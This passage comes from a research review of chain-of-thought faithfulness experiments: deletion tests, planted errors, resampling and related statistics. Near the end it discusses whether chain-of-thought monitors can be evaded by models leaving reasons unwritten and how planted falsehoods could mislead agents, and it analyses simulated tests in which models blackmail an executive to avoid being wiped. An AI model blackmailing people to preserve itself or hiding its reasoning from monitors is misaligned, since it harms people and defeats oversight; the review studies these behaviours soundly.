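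Saffarini also showed the models corrupted chains and asked whether they contained an error. The models identified one in only 4.1% of trials with a hint and 1.5% without. If models almost never notice the errors, bypass is a more likely reason for unchanged answers than silent correction. Yet it is hard to believe that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 miss 96% of planted errors after a hint, when a quarter of those errors are wrong sums or products in short problems. The result also depends heavily on presentation. When the chains followed a "Step 1, Step 2" template, apparent detection rose above 95%. Saffarini regards this higher figure as the artefact, because the template reduces the task to matching strings. Both figures may reflect the format more than the models' ability to detect errors, so the fifth of trials is best read as an upper limit on bypass in this set of problems.

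### Which text do these tests alter?

OpenAI has hidden the reasoning of its o-series models since the first, o1. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1's users see its answer and a count of its reasoning tokens, but not the reasoning itself. o4-mini belongs to the same series, so the sentences that Basu and Chakraborty deleted must have come from an explanation it wrote after its hidden reasoning had finished. The same is true of GPT-5 in Saffarini's experiment. In *Grok 4*, the programmer Simon Willison noted at the release of xAI's model that users could neither see its reasoning tokens nor turn its reasoning off.

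For such a model, low necessity means that the answer stayed the same when a sentence was removed from the explanation. The hidden chain could still have been essential. The model can also do new hidden reasoning about the question on every request, and nobody outside the company can check whether it did.

The altered text also appears in the user's message, so the model processes it as user input. A model might reasonably rely less on such text than on reasoning it has just written. Deletion tests on closed models therefore measure something slightly different from tests that edit a chain in place.

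Basu and Chakraborty report that GPT-OSS-120B answered 62% of medical questions with a single token, such as "B", though one of their tables implies 48%. They call this "output rigidity" and suggest that it may be the strongest sign of a shortcut. But the single token was probably only the model's final answer, written after reasoning that their program didn't collect. OpenAI trained the model to write its chain of thought in a channel called "analysis" and its answer in a separate channel called "final".

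Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, handled missing reasoning more cautiously. They edited medical questions for 14 models, for example by changing "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the edit and whether the answer changed. In 72.9% of cases across the eleven open models, the reasoning didn't mention the edit and the answer stayed the same. They didn't have the written reasoning for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so they left this figure blank for those models and reported only how often the answers changed.

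Their 72.9% doesn't measure how often reasoning is decorative. In the mountain-sickness example, Llama-3.1-8B misread the question, reasoned about the acute form, and chose the drug for it, so its reasoning may well have led to its answer. Two clinicians also judged that the original answer was still defensible for 98.5% of the edited questions they reviewed, so an unchanged answer is usually no sign of trouble. Accuracy stayed about the same when the chain was corrupted or not requested at all, which is better evidence that the reasoning is decorative. This result fits Claude's 1.7% on MedQA and suggests that medical exam questions often don't need written reasoning.

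Results from closed models can also be hard to replicate, because companies withdraw the models. The first version of *Interventional Grounding Audits* used Claude Sonnet 4, which was no longer available when the test was repeated, so the rerun used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first version, the older model had seemed to comment on the reasoning instead of continuing it. The rerun also showed that this result came from a fault in how the test had generated its altered premises.

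Open reasoning models avoid most of these difficulties because anyone can read and edit the full chain. When Scalena and colleagues edited gpt-oss-20b's actual reasoning, its answers often changed. That model is smaller and the problems were harder, but the result is a good reason to doubt that GPT-OSS-120B's near-zero scores reflect how it uses its chain of thought.

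## Planting an error and letting the model continue

With an open model, an experimenter can alter a step in the model's own chain of thought, delete everything after it and let the model continue. This avoids a problem with the deletion tests, where the model could copy its answer from a later step. Lanham and colleagues planted mistakes this way in 2023, but they only recorded whether the final answer changed. Jia and Mu also classify what the model writes after the mistake. They conclude that models mostly ignore their written reasoning on easy tasks and depend on it for hard ones, though the evidence for the second claim is better.

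### The test on one problem

Jia and Mu use only questions that the model has already answered correctly in three or more steps. They choose a step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the chain, put an error in it, cut the chain there, and have the model continue.

In their GSM8K example, someone with 5 apples buys 3 more, and the model writes "Total = 5 + 3 = 8". In the altered step she buys 7 more, for a total of 12. The model can respond in three ways:

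- Bypass: it carries on as if the step had been right, and writes that she has 8 apples.
- Self-correction: it points out that the problem says 3 apples and not 7, and gets 8.
- Error propagation: it carries on with 12.

In practice, error propagation includes every continuation that ends in a wrong answer. An answer of 9 would count too, even though it follows from neither version of the step.

On GSM8K, the edits change a number or swap an operator. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, they are verbal, such as confidently asserting a wrong option, ruling out the right one, reversing a conclusion, adding a misleading analogy or denying a fact.

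### Error propagation across tasks

Most of the results come from 21,238 continuations by Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. Jia and Mu repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B and on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives each model's ordinary accuracy, followed by its rate of error propagation, in percent:

| Question set | Gemma | Llama | DeepSeek-R1 distillation |
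|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 / 3.9 | 55.3 / 12.4 | 38.5 / 5.1 |
| MMLU | 74.8 / 22.3 | 40.8 / 62.8 | 52.4 / 2.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 / 40.9 | 40.1 / 65.5 | 20.2 / 16.8 |

Gemma followed errors about ten times as often on BIG-Bench Hard as on GSM8K. On every set, Llama was less accurate than Gemma and followed errors more often. The two harder sets received the same five verbal edits, and each edit misled Gemma more often on BIG-Bench Hard than on the other set, by about 13 to 24 percentage points.

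The rates also vary widely within MMLU, where every question has four options. Gemma followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology, where its accuracy was 93%, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%. Jia and Mu consider this spread their cleanest evidence that difficulty affects how often a model follows a planted error.

But lucky guesses could produce much of the same pattern. Suppose that Gemma knows some of the answers and guesses evenly among the four options on the rest. If its accuracy is $a$, lucky guesses make up $(1-a)/3a$ of its correct answers. If any disturbance makes it guess again, it will be wrong three times out of four, so the share of correct answers that turn wrong is

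$$\frac{1-a}{3a}\times\frac{3}{4}=\frac{1-a}{4a}$$

This comes to 2% for high-school psychology and 44% for college mathematics, so guessing alone could account for most of the gap. High-school physics supports Jia and Mu better, because the formula gives 12% but Gemma followed 35% of the errors.

A control with harmless edits would help. If rewording a step without adding an error also changed 40% of the answers in college mathematics, the errors would explain little. Jia and Mu have some evidence that Gemma used the planted content, because words found only in the altered step reappeared more often in continuations that ended in a wrong answer. On MMLU, though, the rates were only 3.8% for those continuations and 1.9% for the others. A more convincing measure would be how often Gemma chose the wrong option that the planted step supported.

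The DeepSeek distillation followed few errors on any of the sets, and the rate at which it followed them didn't rise steadily as its accuracy fell. Jia and Mu attribute this to reinforcement learning, which they think gave the model a habit of checking its work. But this model, like the other distillations, was not itself trained with reinforcement learning.

Another difference is that Jia and Mu planted the errors in the worked solution, after the model had finished thinking. If the thinking stayed in its context, the model could have taken the right values from there. The low rates therefore don't show how the model responds to errors in its thinking.

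### Difficulty or kind of error?

GSM8K was both the easiest set and the only one with numerical errors, so either could explain Gemma's low rate there. To separate them, Jia and Mu ran the missing combinations. They rewrote the verbal edits to assert a wrong number and planted them in GSM8K chains, and they planted numerical errors in harder problems, including the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. Gemma's rates of error propagation were:

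| | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical errors | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Verbal errors | 6.5% | 18.6% |

With numerical errors, moving to the harder task raised the rate at which the model followed the error by 61 points. This is the study's best evidence that a model can depend heavily on a written step, because guessing is unlikely to explain the increase when the answer is a whole number. The size of the error made little difference. Adding 1 to a number, doubling it, or doubling it and adding 3 gave rates between 64.5% and 68.1% on multistep arithmetic. Llama showed a similar increase, following about 12% of numerical errors on GSM8K and 78% on multistep arithmetic.

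With verbal errors, however, the harder task raises the rate by only 12 points. Within multistep arithmetic, switching from verbal to numerical errors raises it by 46 points. So it's surprising that Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the explained deviance to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of error.

These figures come from a logistic regression on 28,584 continuations. Where $p$ is the probability of error propagation, the model is

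$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{type}+\beta_2\,\text{difficulty}+\beta_3\,(\text{type}\times\text{difficulty})$$

Deviance measures how poorly predicted probabilities fit the observed outcomes. Jia and Mu added the terms one at a time. Type lowered the deviance by 29.4, difficulty by a further 3,567.0 and the interaction by another 13.8, so difficulty accounted for about 99% of the total reduction.

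That is a share of only the deviance the regression explains. The published rates imply a total deviance of about 31,800, and the regression's three terms together account for roughly 11% of it. The regression therefore omits most of what determines whether Gemma follows a particular error.

The partition is also sequential, so each share depends on the order in which the terms enter. When difficulty enters first, its share drops to 96.7% and the share for type rises to 2.9%. Jia and Mu reasonably say that this doesn't change the ranking.

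Their measure of difficulty is a bigger problem. They ranked the tasks in four levels, with GSM8K at the bottom, then MMLU, then most of BIG-Bench Hard, and multistep arithmetic at the top. The top level contains only numerical errors, so the regression attributes the 64.5% to difficulty and mostly hides the 46-point effect of error type inside that task. Treating all of BIG-Bench Hard as one level raises the interaction's share from 0.4% to 2.0%. About 86% of the errors in the sample are verbal, which also limits how much error type could explain. Because the levels are really question sets, "difficulty" also includes anything else that differs between them, such as answer format.

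The verbal errors may have been a poor fit for arithmetic, because Jia and Mu adapted them for GSM8K from originals designed around lettered options. In many of the continuations that human annotators reclassified, the planted step named either an option that didn't exist or the correct one. It would be reasonable for Gemma to ignore a claim that the answer is (B) when the problem has no (B).

The four rates fit the conclusion that Gemma goes wrong when it needs the planted number and can't easily work it out again, which is narrower than "difficulty dominates". The model can easily add 5 and 3 again, but an error in the middle of a long nested expression is much harder to undo because the model has to go back through the expression to find the right value.

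### Where bypass ends and self-correction begins

The language model Claude Haiku classified most of the cases that simple rules couldn't. To test how much the prompt mattered, Jia and Mu had Haiku reclassify the 15,336 continuations with right answers using four different prompts. The share classified as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Any conclusion that depends on distinguishing bypass from self-correction is therefore weak, including the claim that the DeepSeek distillation corrects itself unusually often.

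The rate of error propagation was necessarily the same under all four prompts, because the judge only saw continuations that ended in the right answer. In a more informative check, two human annotators labelled 500 of Gemma's continuations without seeing the original labels. They agreed with each other on whether each one was error propagation. They also labelled as bypass 86 of the 119 continuations the judge had labelled as self-correction. This disagreement probably arose because the prompt told the judge to count a continuation as self-correction if it used the right value without mentioning the error.

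On GSM8K and MMLU, the annotators confirmed every case of error propagation that they checked. On BIG-Bench Hard, they rejected 14 of 35 cases because the model had given the right answer. Usually, the scoring program had mistaken a stray letter "A" for the answer. In a small random sample, correcting these scoring mistakes lowered the error propagation rate on BIG-Bench Hard from 44% (11 of 25) to 24% (6 of 25), while the rate on MMLU was 15% (4 of 27). The order is still what Jia and Mu expected, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance.

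The scoring failures affected tasks whose answers are words or option letters. Some of the highest rates in BIG-Bench Hard, including geometric shapes (96.8%) and formal fallacies (87.1%), come from such tasks and may be too high. Multistep arithmetic has whole-number answers, which the program scored by value, so its 64.5% rate should be unaffected.

### Recovering by redoing the calculation

The design's main limitation is that a model that recovers from the planted error may have worked out the answer again in the new steps it writes. Jia and Mu argue that if the model still reaches the right answer, the written chain did not determine it. They also say that forcing the model to continue prevents it from working out the answer again from the question, but the question is still in the context and the model can write as many new steps as it needs.

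Suppose we change the first line of the bill for crates and packs to "3 × 14 = 47". The model might continue with "5 × 12 = 60", then write "42 + 60 = 102", using the correct 42 instead of the planted 47. This would probably count as bypass, even though the model may still have needed the line about the packs and may have needed to write the final sum.

One of Jia and Mu's own borderline examples shows how easily this happens. The planted step claims that "not(True)" is True, and the model then evaluates "not(True) and False" correctly, step by step, in writing. Their definition makes this bypass. (The planted claim would also have led to the right answer, since "True and False" is False, so this case can't show whether the model used it.)

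An earlier study, *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024), avoided that last problem. The researchers ran a continuation test on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, and checked by hand that each planted number would change the final answer if the model followed it. They also classified the recoveries by hand as open or silent. All three models recovered more often when the planted number was 101 too large than when it was 1 too large.

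In tests of GPT-4, Yee and colleagues also varied how much correct information remained in the text. GPT-4 recovered most often when the right number appeared earlier, in the question or the reasoning, less often when the error was a miscalculated new value, and least often when the wrong value appeared twice. We'd expect this pattern if the model looks for the right number in the text, so its recoveries are partly evidence that it uses the text. This may also help explain why Gemma followed 33.5% of early errors but 22.5% of late ones, since a late error has more correct working above it.

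The most direct evidence of recalculation comes from Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They had GPT-5 write the first part of a solution, ending in an arithmetic error, and put it at the start of the model's thinking. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for \$2 each. The planted line says 3 + 4 = 6. A 32-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 followed the error through the rest of its thinking and concluded that she earns \$20. Then, in the answer it wrote after thinking, it calculated 3 + 4 = 7, 16 − 7 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18, and gave the correct answer, \$18.

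This happened in 74% of GSM8K problems for that model, and in 55% to 77% across the three R1 distillations. It was nearly as common on newly written problems, so the models can't simply have memorized the answers. Phan and colleagues call it hidden self-correction and think the model detects the error internally. It may, but their examples could also arise without detection. The answer text contains the correct sums, and a model that routinely writes out a fresh solution would replace the wrong sum without detecting the error.

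They also hid the question while the model wrote its answer, leaving it only the chain of thought with the planted error. The 32-billion-parameter model still recovered from the error in 67% of GSM8K problems. It had to get the numbers in those problems from the chain of thought, so it almost certainly used its written reasoning. But because the planted error didn't affect the answer, a continuation test would have counted these cases as evidence that the model didn't use that reasoning.

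An experimenter could test how much a recovery depends on new text by also forcing the model to answer immediately after the error. If the model gives the right answer both ways, it didn't need to write more. If it recovers only when it can continue, the new steps probably mattered. In one version of their test, Phan and colleagues ended the thinking right after the error. The model recovered in 80% of problems, but it could still write out its working in the answer.

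### Seven ways to interrupt a chain

Reasoning models recover from most interruptions if they have room to continue. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine open models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine could solve. It interrupted each chain at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and sampled eight continuations at each. A model passed if at least five of the eight were correct.

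The table shows the percentage by which each of the seven interventions changed the length of the chain for three of the models. The first two are distillations of DeepSeek-R1, and the third, QwQ-32B, is a larger reasoning model from the Qwen family.

| Intervention | Qwen-1.5B | Qwen-7B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct step by another model | +14 | 0 | +8 |
| A paraphrase of the chain so far | −37 | −60 | −44 |
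| Random characters | +111 | +34 | +6 |
| A paragraph from Wikipedia | +665 | +124 | +167 |
| A wrong step | +32 | +9 | +16 |
| A false mathematical fact | +66 | +15 | +18 |
| The start of an unrelated chain of thought | +146 | +21 | +35 |

Most models passed the test on nearly every problem, whatever the intervention. When the intervention came 30% of the way through the chain of thought, QwQ-32B passed on 99.3% of problems and the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 65.3%. On the logic problems, von Recum and colleagues also planted up to five wrong steps, letting the model write a paragraph of its own reasoning after each. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 99.8% with one wrong step to 99.1% with five, and the smallest model's fell from 63.4% to 45.6%.

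They also let one model finish another's interrupted chain. QwQ-32B passed on 97.1% of problems when it took over from the smallest model, while the smallest model passed on 67.1% when it took over from QwQ-32B. The ability of the model finishing the chain evidently matters most at this point, which fits the idea that models recover by redoing the work.

The extra length measures part of the work a model does to fix a planted error. For seven of the nine models, a wrong step made the chain between 9% and 20% longer. A Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the chain much more, even though it contained nothing false about the problem. After almost any intervention, including a correct step, Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much as before, so fixing errors can't explain its extra text.

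Right after most interventions, the models wrote more expressions of doubt, such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right", but the rate returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing reduced such expressions. It made the text more assertive, the models continued in that style, and accuracy fell more consistently than under any other intervention. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt helps models recover. Lanham and colleagues had found that paraphrasing hardly affected accuracy, but their chains were much shorter and probably contained few checks that a paraphrase could remove. Some paraphrases may also have lost content, since a language model judged that 2% to 8% of a sample of them were not equivalent to the original text.

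These recovery rates are probably somewhat too high for real errors. In the paper's example problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number makes a number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The step meant to be wrong sets 500 plus the number equal to 12 less than nine times the number, which is correct. If the model that wrote the errors often failed like this, some responses counted as recoveries had no error to recover from. Every model could also already solve the problems, so the rates don't apply to problems at the limit of a model's ability, where Jia and Mu found the most error propagation.

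### When a correction counts as unfaithful

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, reach a much less favourable conclusion with a similar intervention. Their benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. For each problem, they had OpenAI's o3 write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer, then placed it at the start of the tested model's thinking. Across twelve open reasoning models, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful by the paper's definition.

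That definition has three conditions. The model's original reasoning and answer must agree. After the intervention, everything from the planted argument to the final answer must also agree, unless the model openly identifies a flaw before changing direction. Finally, the planted argument must change the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer.

The third condition oddly penalizes self-correction. If the model reads the flawed argument, explains what is wrong with it, and returns to its original answer, Han and colleagues count it as unfaithful because its reasoning and answer both end up where they started. Yet most users would want the model to do this. In the apples example, a model would fail for pointing out that the problem says 3 and pass for answering 12.

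This makes Han and colleagues' result on reinforcement learning hard to interpret. They compared two open models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the final answer is right. The share of faithful results fell from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. They suggest that the rewards encourage right answers and a particular format but do not encourage coherent reasoning.

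That may be true, but a model that learned to catch more errors would also score lower. For MiMo after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the third condition accounts for 69% of the failures, or about 37% of all results. If a response meets the other two conditions, it can fail the third only by openly rejecting the planted argument. So unless most of those responses also had other faults, a large part of MiMo's "unfaithfulness" was successful self-correction. Scoring open corrections separately, before and after reinforcement learning, would show how much of the drop they explain.

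The low scores in mathematics (28%) and code (24%), compared with 70% in law, may have a similar cause. An arithmetic error is easier to identify than a weak legal argument, and a model that rejects the planted argument gets no credit.

Han and colleagues found that the two gpt-oss models usually became inconsistent where the planted argument ended and their own text began, changing direction without explanation. The 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation most often became inconsistent between its thinking and the explanation that followed. Phan and colleagues saw the same model replace \$20 with \$18 at that point, so the two studies probably observed the same behaviour. Someone reading the thinking would expect a different answer from the one the model was about to give.

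### What follows for monitoring

Jia and Mu argue that their results create a problem for anyone who monitors a model by reading its chain of thought. They say the model ignores its chain of thought on easy tasks, so a monitor learns nothing from reading it, and follows wrong steps on hard tasks, so errors spread before a monitor can intervene.

A chain of thought can predict a model's final answer even when it doesn't cause that answer. Phan and colleagues checked unaltered chains of thought on GSM8K and MATH-500, and found that the thinking and the final answer were both right or both wrong in 97% to 100% of cases. When the 32-billion-parameter model's thinking reached a wrong answer on GSM8K, the final answer was wrong about nine times out of ten. A monitor that spotted the mistake in the thinking would usually have been right to flag the answer, even though the same models recovered from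 most planted errors.

This shows only that the text predicts whether the answer is right. Many monitors look for misbehaviour, and a model that can do a task without its chain of thought could leave its reasons out of the text. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of unwritten reasoning suggest that the range of such tasks is growing. That is a serious worry for monitoring, but it comes from what models can do without writing, and seeing a model bypass a planted arithmetic error adds little to it.

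In most uses of monitoring, a monitor has enough time to catch an error. If a model depends on its written steps, the step that causes a wrong answer appears in the chain of thought, and the monitor can read the whole chain before a user sees the answer or a program carries out an action. Korbak and colleagues base their case for monitoring on tasks where the model has to think in writing, so if models often carry errors through to their answers on hard tasks, that is, if anything, encouraging. Time is short only if the model's output takes effect as it is written, or if checking a step is as hard as solving the problem.

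Jia and Mu's stronger point is about text the model didn't write, such as search results, the output of other models or instructions hidden in a web page. An AI agent's reasoning may include any of these, and they could contain an error or a deliberate falsehood. Gemma followed nearly two-thirds of the wrong numbers in multistep arithmetic, a rate high enough to be useful to an attacker. Larger reasoning models would probably do better, judging by how QwQ-32B coped with five wrong steps in a row, but no one in these studies tried to deceive them on problems they could only just solve.

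## Resampling the model's own reasoning instead of editing it

Most of the tests so far insert text that the model did not write at that point in its chain of thought. When the model recovers from a planted error, it may do so because the inserted sentence conflicts with the question and the earlier reasoning, and it follows those instead. In that case, the test measures how the model treats text that doesn't fit, which may be quite different from how it treats its own reasoning.

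In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call text on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it given everything before it, and off-policy otherwise. (In reinforcement learning, a policy is what determines a system's next action, which here is the next token.) A sensible sentence can still be off-policy, for example if it comes from another model's chain of thought or from the same model's reasoning in a different context.

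In one scenario, the model plays an email assistant called Alex, which an executive named Kyle is about to wipe. One chain of thought notes that only Kyle can start the wipe and that it requires his passcode. The experimenters inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this" there, and the model then quoted an email about Kyle's keycard as if the sentence weren't there. In another chain, the model was speculating that Kyle's lover might have his passcode. It then generated its own sentence of doubt, "However, that's speculative", which referred to the idea under discussion, and it dropped that idea and considered writing to the board.

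In resampling, the experimenter has the model regenerate the rest of its reasoning many times from a chosen point, and compares the answers it reaches with and without a given sentence. The model writes all of the reasoning itself, so the test adds no foreign text.

### A hundred continuations from every sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resampled the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences. From the start of every sentence, the model wrote 100 new continuations, called rollouts, each ending in an answer.

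Let $A_{S_i}$ be the answer when the model continues from sentence $S_i$, and $A'_{S_i}$ the answer when it writes a new sentence $T_i$ in that place and continues from there. Often the model writes nearly the same sentence again, and these rollouts reveal little about what happens without it. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only the rollouts in which $T_i$ differs in meaning from $S_i$. To judge this, they use a separate model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and count two sentences as different if the similarity of their lists is below the median for all pairs of sentences in the data. The counterfactual importance of the sentence is then

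$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far apart two distributions are. For each possible answer, it multiplies the probability without the sentence by the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the probability with the sentence. The divergence is the sum of these products, which is zero if the sentence makes no difference.

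In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first gets 20 by counting four bits for each of the five digits. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which is only three bits, so the right answer is 19. The share of rollouts with the right answer fell steadily between sentences 6 and 12 of one chain, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal.

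To see how the formula works, suppose that 80% of the rollouts with sentence 13 end in 19 and 20% end in 20, while the rollouts with a different sentence split evenly. (These percentages are invented.) The importance is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} \approx 0.22$$

Forcing an answer doesn't reveal the role of sentence 13, because that sentence only sets up the calculation. The True Thinking Score can miss preparatory steps in the same way. When Bogdan and colleagues ran both kinds of test on their chains, calculations had the largest effect under forced answers. Under resampling, sentences that make a plan or express uncertainty, including backtracking such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier", had more effect than calculations or recalled facts. They call the most influential sentences thought anchors.

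A calculation can get a low score even if the model uses it, because resampling measures whether writing this sentence instead of another changed where the reasoning went. A step that the model would nearly always write anyway makes little difference by that measure. For example, once the model has decided to convert 66666 to decimal, it will usually get 419,430 whichever sentence comes next, and it needs that number to get to 19 by this route.

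The similarity test may also lower the scores of calculations. "42 + 60 = 102" and "42 + 60 = 107" have almost the same wording, so the test would probably count them as the same sentence. The method would then discard rollouts with that error, even though such rollouts show how much the sum matters.

As a check, Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured how its predictions for each later sentence changed. They compared these effects with how much resampling a sentence changed the chance that each later sentence would appear. The two measures were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 chains, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention isolates direct effects, while resampling also captures indirect effects through other sentences.

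### Ideas that come back

If the model leaves out a sentence but makes the same point three sentences later, the sentence will look unimportant even if the model needs the idea. Bogdan and colleagues had not formally examined this kind of error correction. *Thought Branches*, which several of the same researchers published a few months later, introduces a measure called resilience to deal with it.

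The procedure starts by resampling the chain from the target sentence onwards. If the new text contains a sentence close enough in meaning to the original, the experimenters go to the closest match and resample again from there. They repeat this as long as

$$\max_j \cos(S_i, S_j) > \tau$$

where the $S_j$ are the new sentences, $\cos$ is the similarity of two sentences and $\tau$ is a threshold. The resilience of $S_i$ is the number of rounds that its content survives.

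Macar and colleagues then define a stricter kind of importance, which they call counterfactual++. It uses only rollouts in which the content is absent from the whole of the remaining chain:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i:\, T_j \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

In the base-16 example, suppose 60 rollouts start with a different sentence. In 30 of them, the model does the decimal conversion later, and 24 of these end in 19. In the other 30, it never does the conversion, and 6 end in 19. The original measure pools all 60, half of which end in 19, and gives 0.22. The stricter measure compares 20% with 80% and gives 0.83.

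The stricter measure also selects rollouts by what the model wrote after the change. Rollouts that never return to an idea may differ in other ways, such as being shorter or settling early on another answer. Some of the 0.83 could come from those differences.

Resilience depends heavily on the threshold, which Macar and colleagues set to the median similarity. If this is the median over all pairs of sentences, as in *Thought Anchors*, half of all pairs count as matches, so a long continuation will nearly always contain one. Each round also starts further along the chain, so the score may partly measure how much of the chain was left.

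### Self-preservation in simulated blackmail

The Alex and Kyle scenario is adapted from one that Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. Emails reveal that Kyle is having an affair, which gives the model a way to threaten him. Models that blackmail him often write things like "My primary goal is survival", and it's natural to take this as their motive.

Macar and colleagues took 20 chains that led to blackmail from each of four open reasoning models and ran 100 rollouts from each sentence. Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds of resampling. Their importance on the stricter measure was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which is effectively zero, because two batches of 100 rollouts drawn from the same even split between two outcomes would differ by about 0.01 on average by chance. Planning sentences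 scored higher. Inserting statements about survival, whether handwritten or resampled, also had almost no effect on how often the models chose blackmail.

The way the measure selects rollouts nearly guarantees a high score for planning, because a chain that never contains a plan to threaten Kyle will rarely end in a threat. The low score for self-preservation is more informative, because a model could easily blackmail someone without ever writing that it wants to survive.

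Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences may be after-the-fact rationalizations, but don't regard the finding as definitive evidence about motives. The prompt already says that Alex will be wiped, and tells the model to consider what its situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. A concern for survival could therefore affect the decision through the prompt, whether or not the model restates it, but the experiment shows that restating it has very little additional effect on the decision.

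### Handwritten and resampled sentences

Macar and colleagues compared the two kinds of intervention by trying to steer models away from blackmail and, in a similar scenario, whistleblowing. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns, a pause, a question, possible consequences or an alternative. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model or from the same model's reasoning in a different context. For the on-policy version, they had the model generate possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning.

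The three off-policy kinds of sentence mostly had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar when the researchers inserted the sentences at random positions instead of the most influential ones.

They also classified the model's immediate reaction, using the 128 characters on either side of the insertion. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model carried on as before ("none") or changed its plan ("shift"). In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept to its plan. The last two columns come from a similar test on MATH problems.

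| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: none | Blackmail: shift | Whistleblowing: none | Whistleblowing: shift | MATH: none | MATH: shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 14.0 | 78.5 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 25.7 | 70.5 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Same model, other context | 27.6 | 62.0 | 17.8 | 77.8 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
| Resampled | 11.4 | 67.4 | 7.1 | 87.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

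In the blackmail scenario, models ignored handwritten sentences more often than resampled ones, but they still changed their plans after 64.7% of the handwritten sentences, compared with 67.4% of the resampled ones. This difference is too small to explain the large gap in outcomes. Perhaps many of the changed plans led to the same outcome by another route. In one example, a handwritten question moved the model from thinking about Kyle's passcode to thinking about how to use his affair against him.

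On MATH, the models ignored resampled sentences more than three times as often as handwritten ones, though their average reaction to a resampled sentence was slightly stronger on a five-point scale (3.84 versus 3.49). Models therefore don't always disregard text they didn't write. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context, since an expression of doubt makes sense after almost any line of algebra.

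A more serious problem with the comparison is that the resampled sentences may carry extra content. The handwritten "pause" in the paper's examples is "Wait, let me think about this more carefully." The resampled one appears to be "Alternatively, suggest a delay to reassess", which offers the model an alternative to blackmail. If the model then asks for a delay, that suggestion is a more likely cause than the pause.

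The effect of the resampled sentence is still real. A transformer computes everything it carries forward from the text so far, so the sentence can influence later reasoning only through its words, not through a hidden intention that produced it. The experiment doesn't show whether those words work because they are on-policy or because they are more specific. Handwritten sentences that propose the same actions would help separate the two explanations. Macar and colleagues had an AI agent write insertions with access to the model's token probabilities, and these were still less effective than resampled sentences. This is evidence that likely wording isn't enough, but specific content could still explain the difference.

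### Moving hinted reasoning to a plain question

Resampling can also show where in a chain an unmentioned hint takes effect. Macar and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter R1 distillation MMLU questions with a note that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one chain that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint from the question and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times from the chain's first sentence, 100 times from its first two, and so on.

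The share of rollouts with the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the model received more of the chain, without a jump at any one sentence. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint. Macar and colleagues describe this as "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small choices about what to recall and when to reconsider. This adds detail to Zaman and Srivastava's finding that a hint can influence the answer through a chain that never mentions it.

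However, they chose chains that ended in the hinted answer. A chain that reached the same wrong answer without a hint might produce the same rising curve, because reasoning that leads to an answer will make that answer more likely as the model reads more of it. Transplanting such chains would show how much of the gradual rise is specific to the hint.

### The cost of resampling

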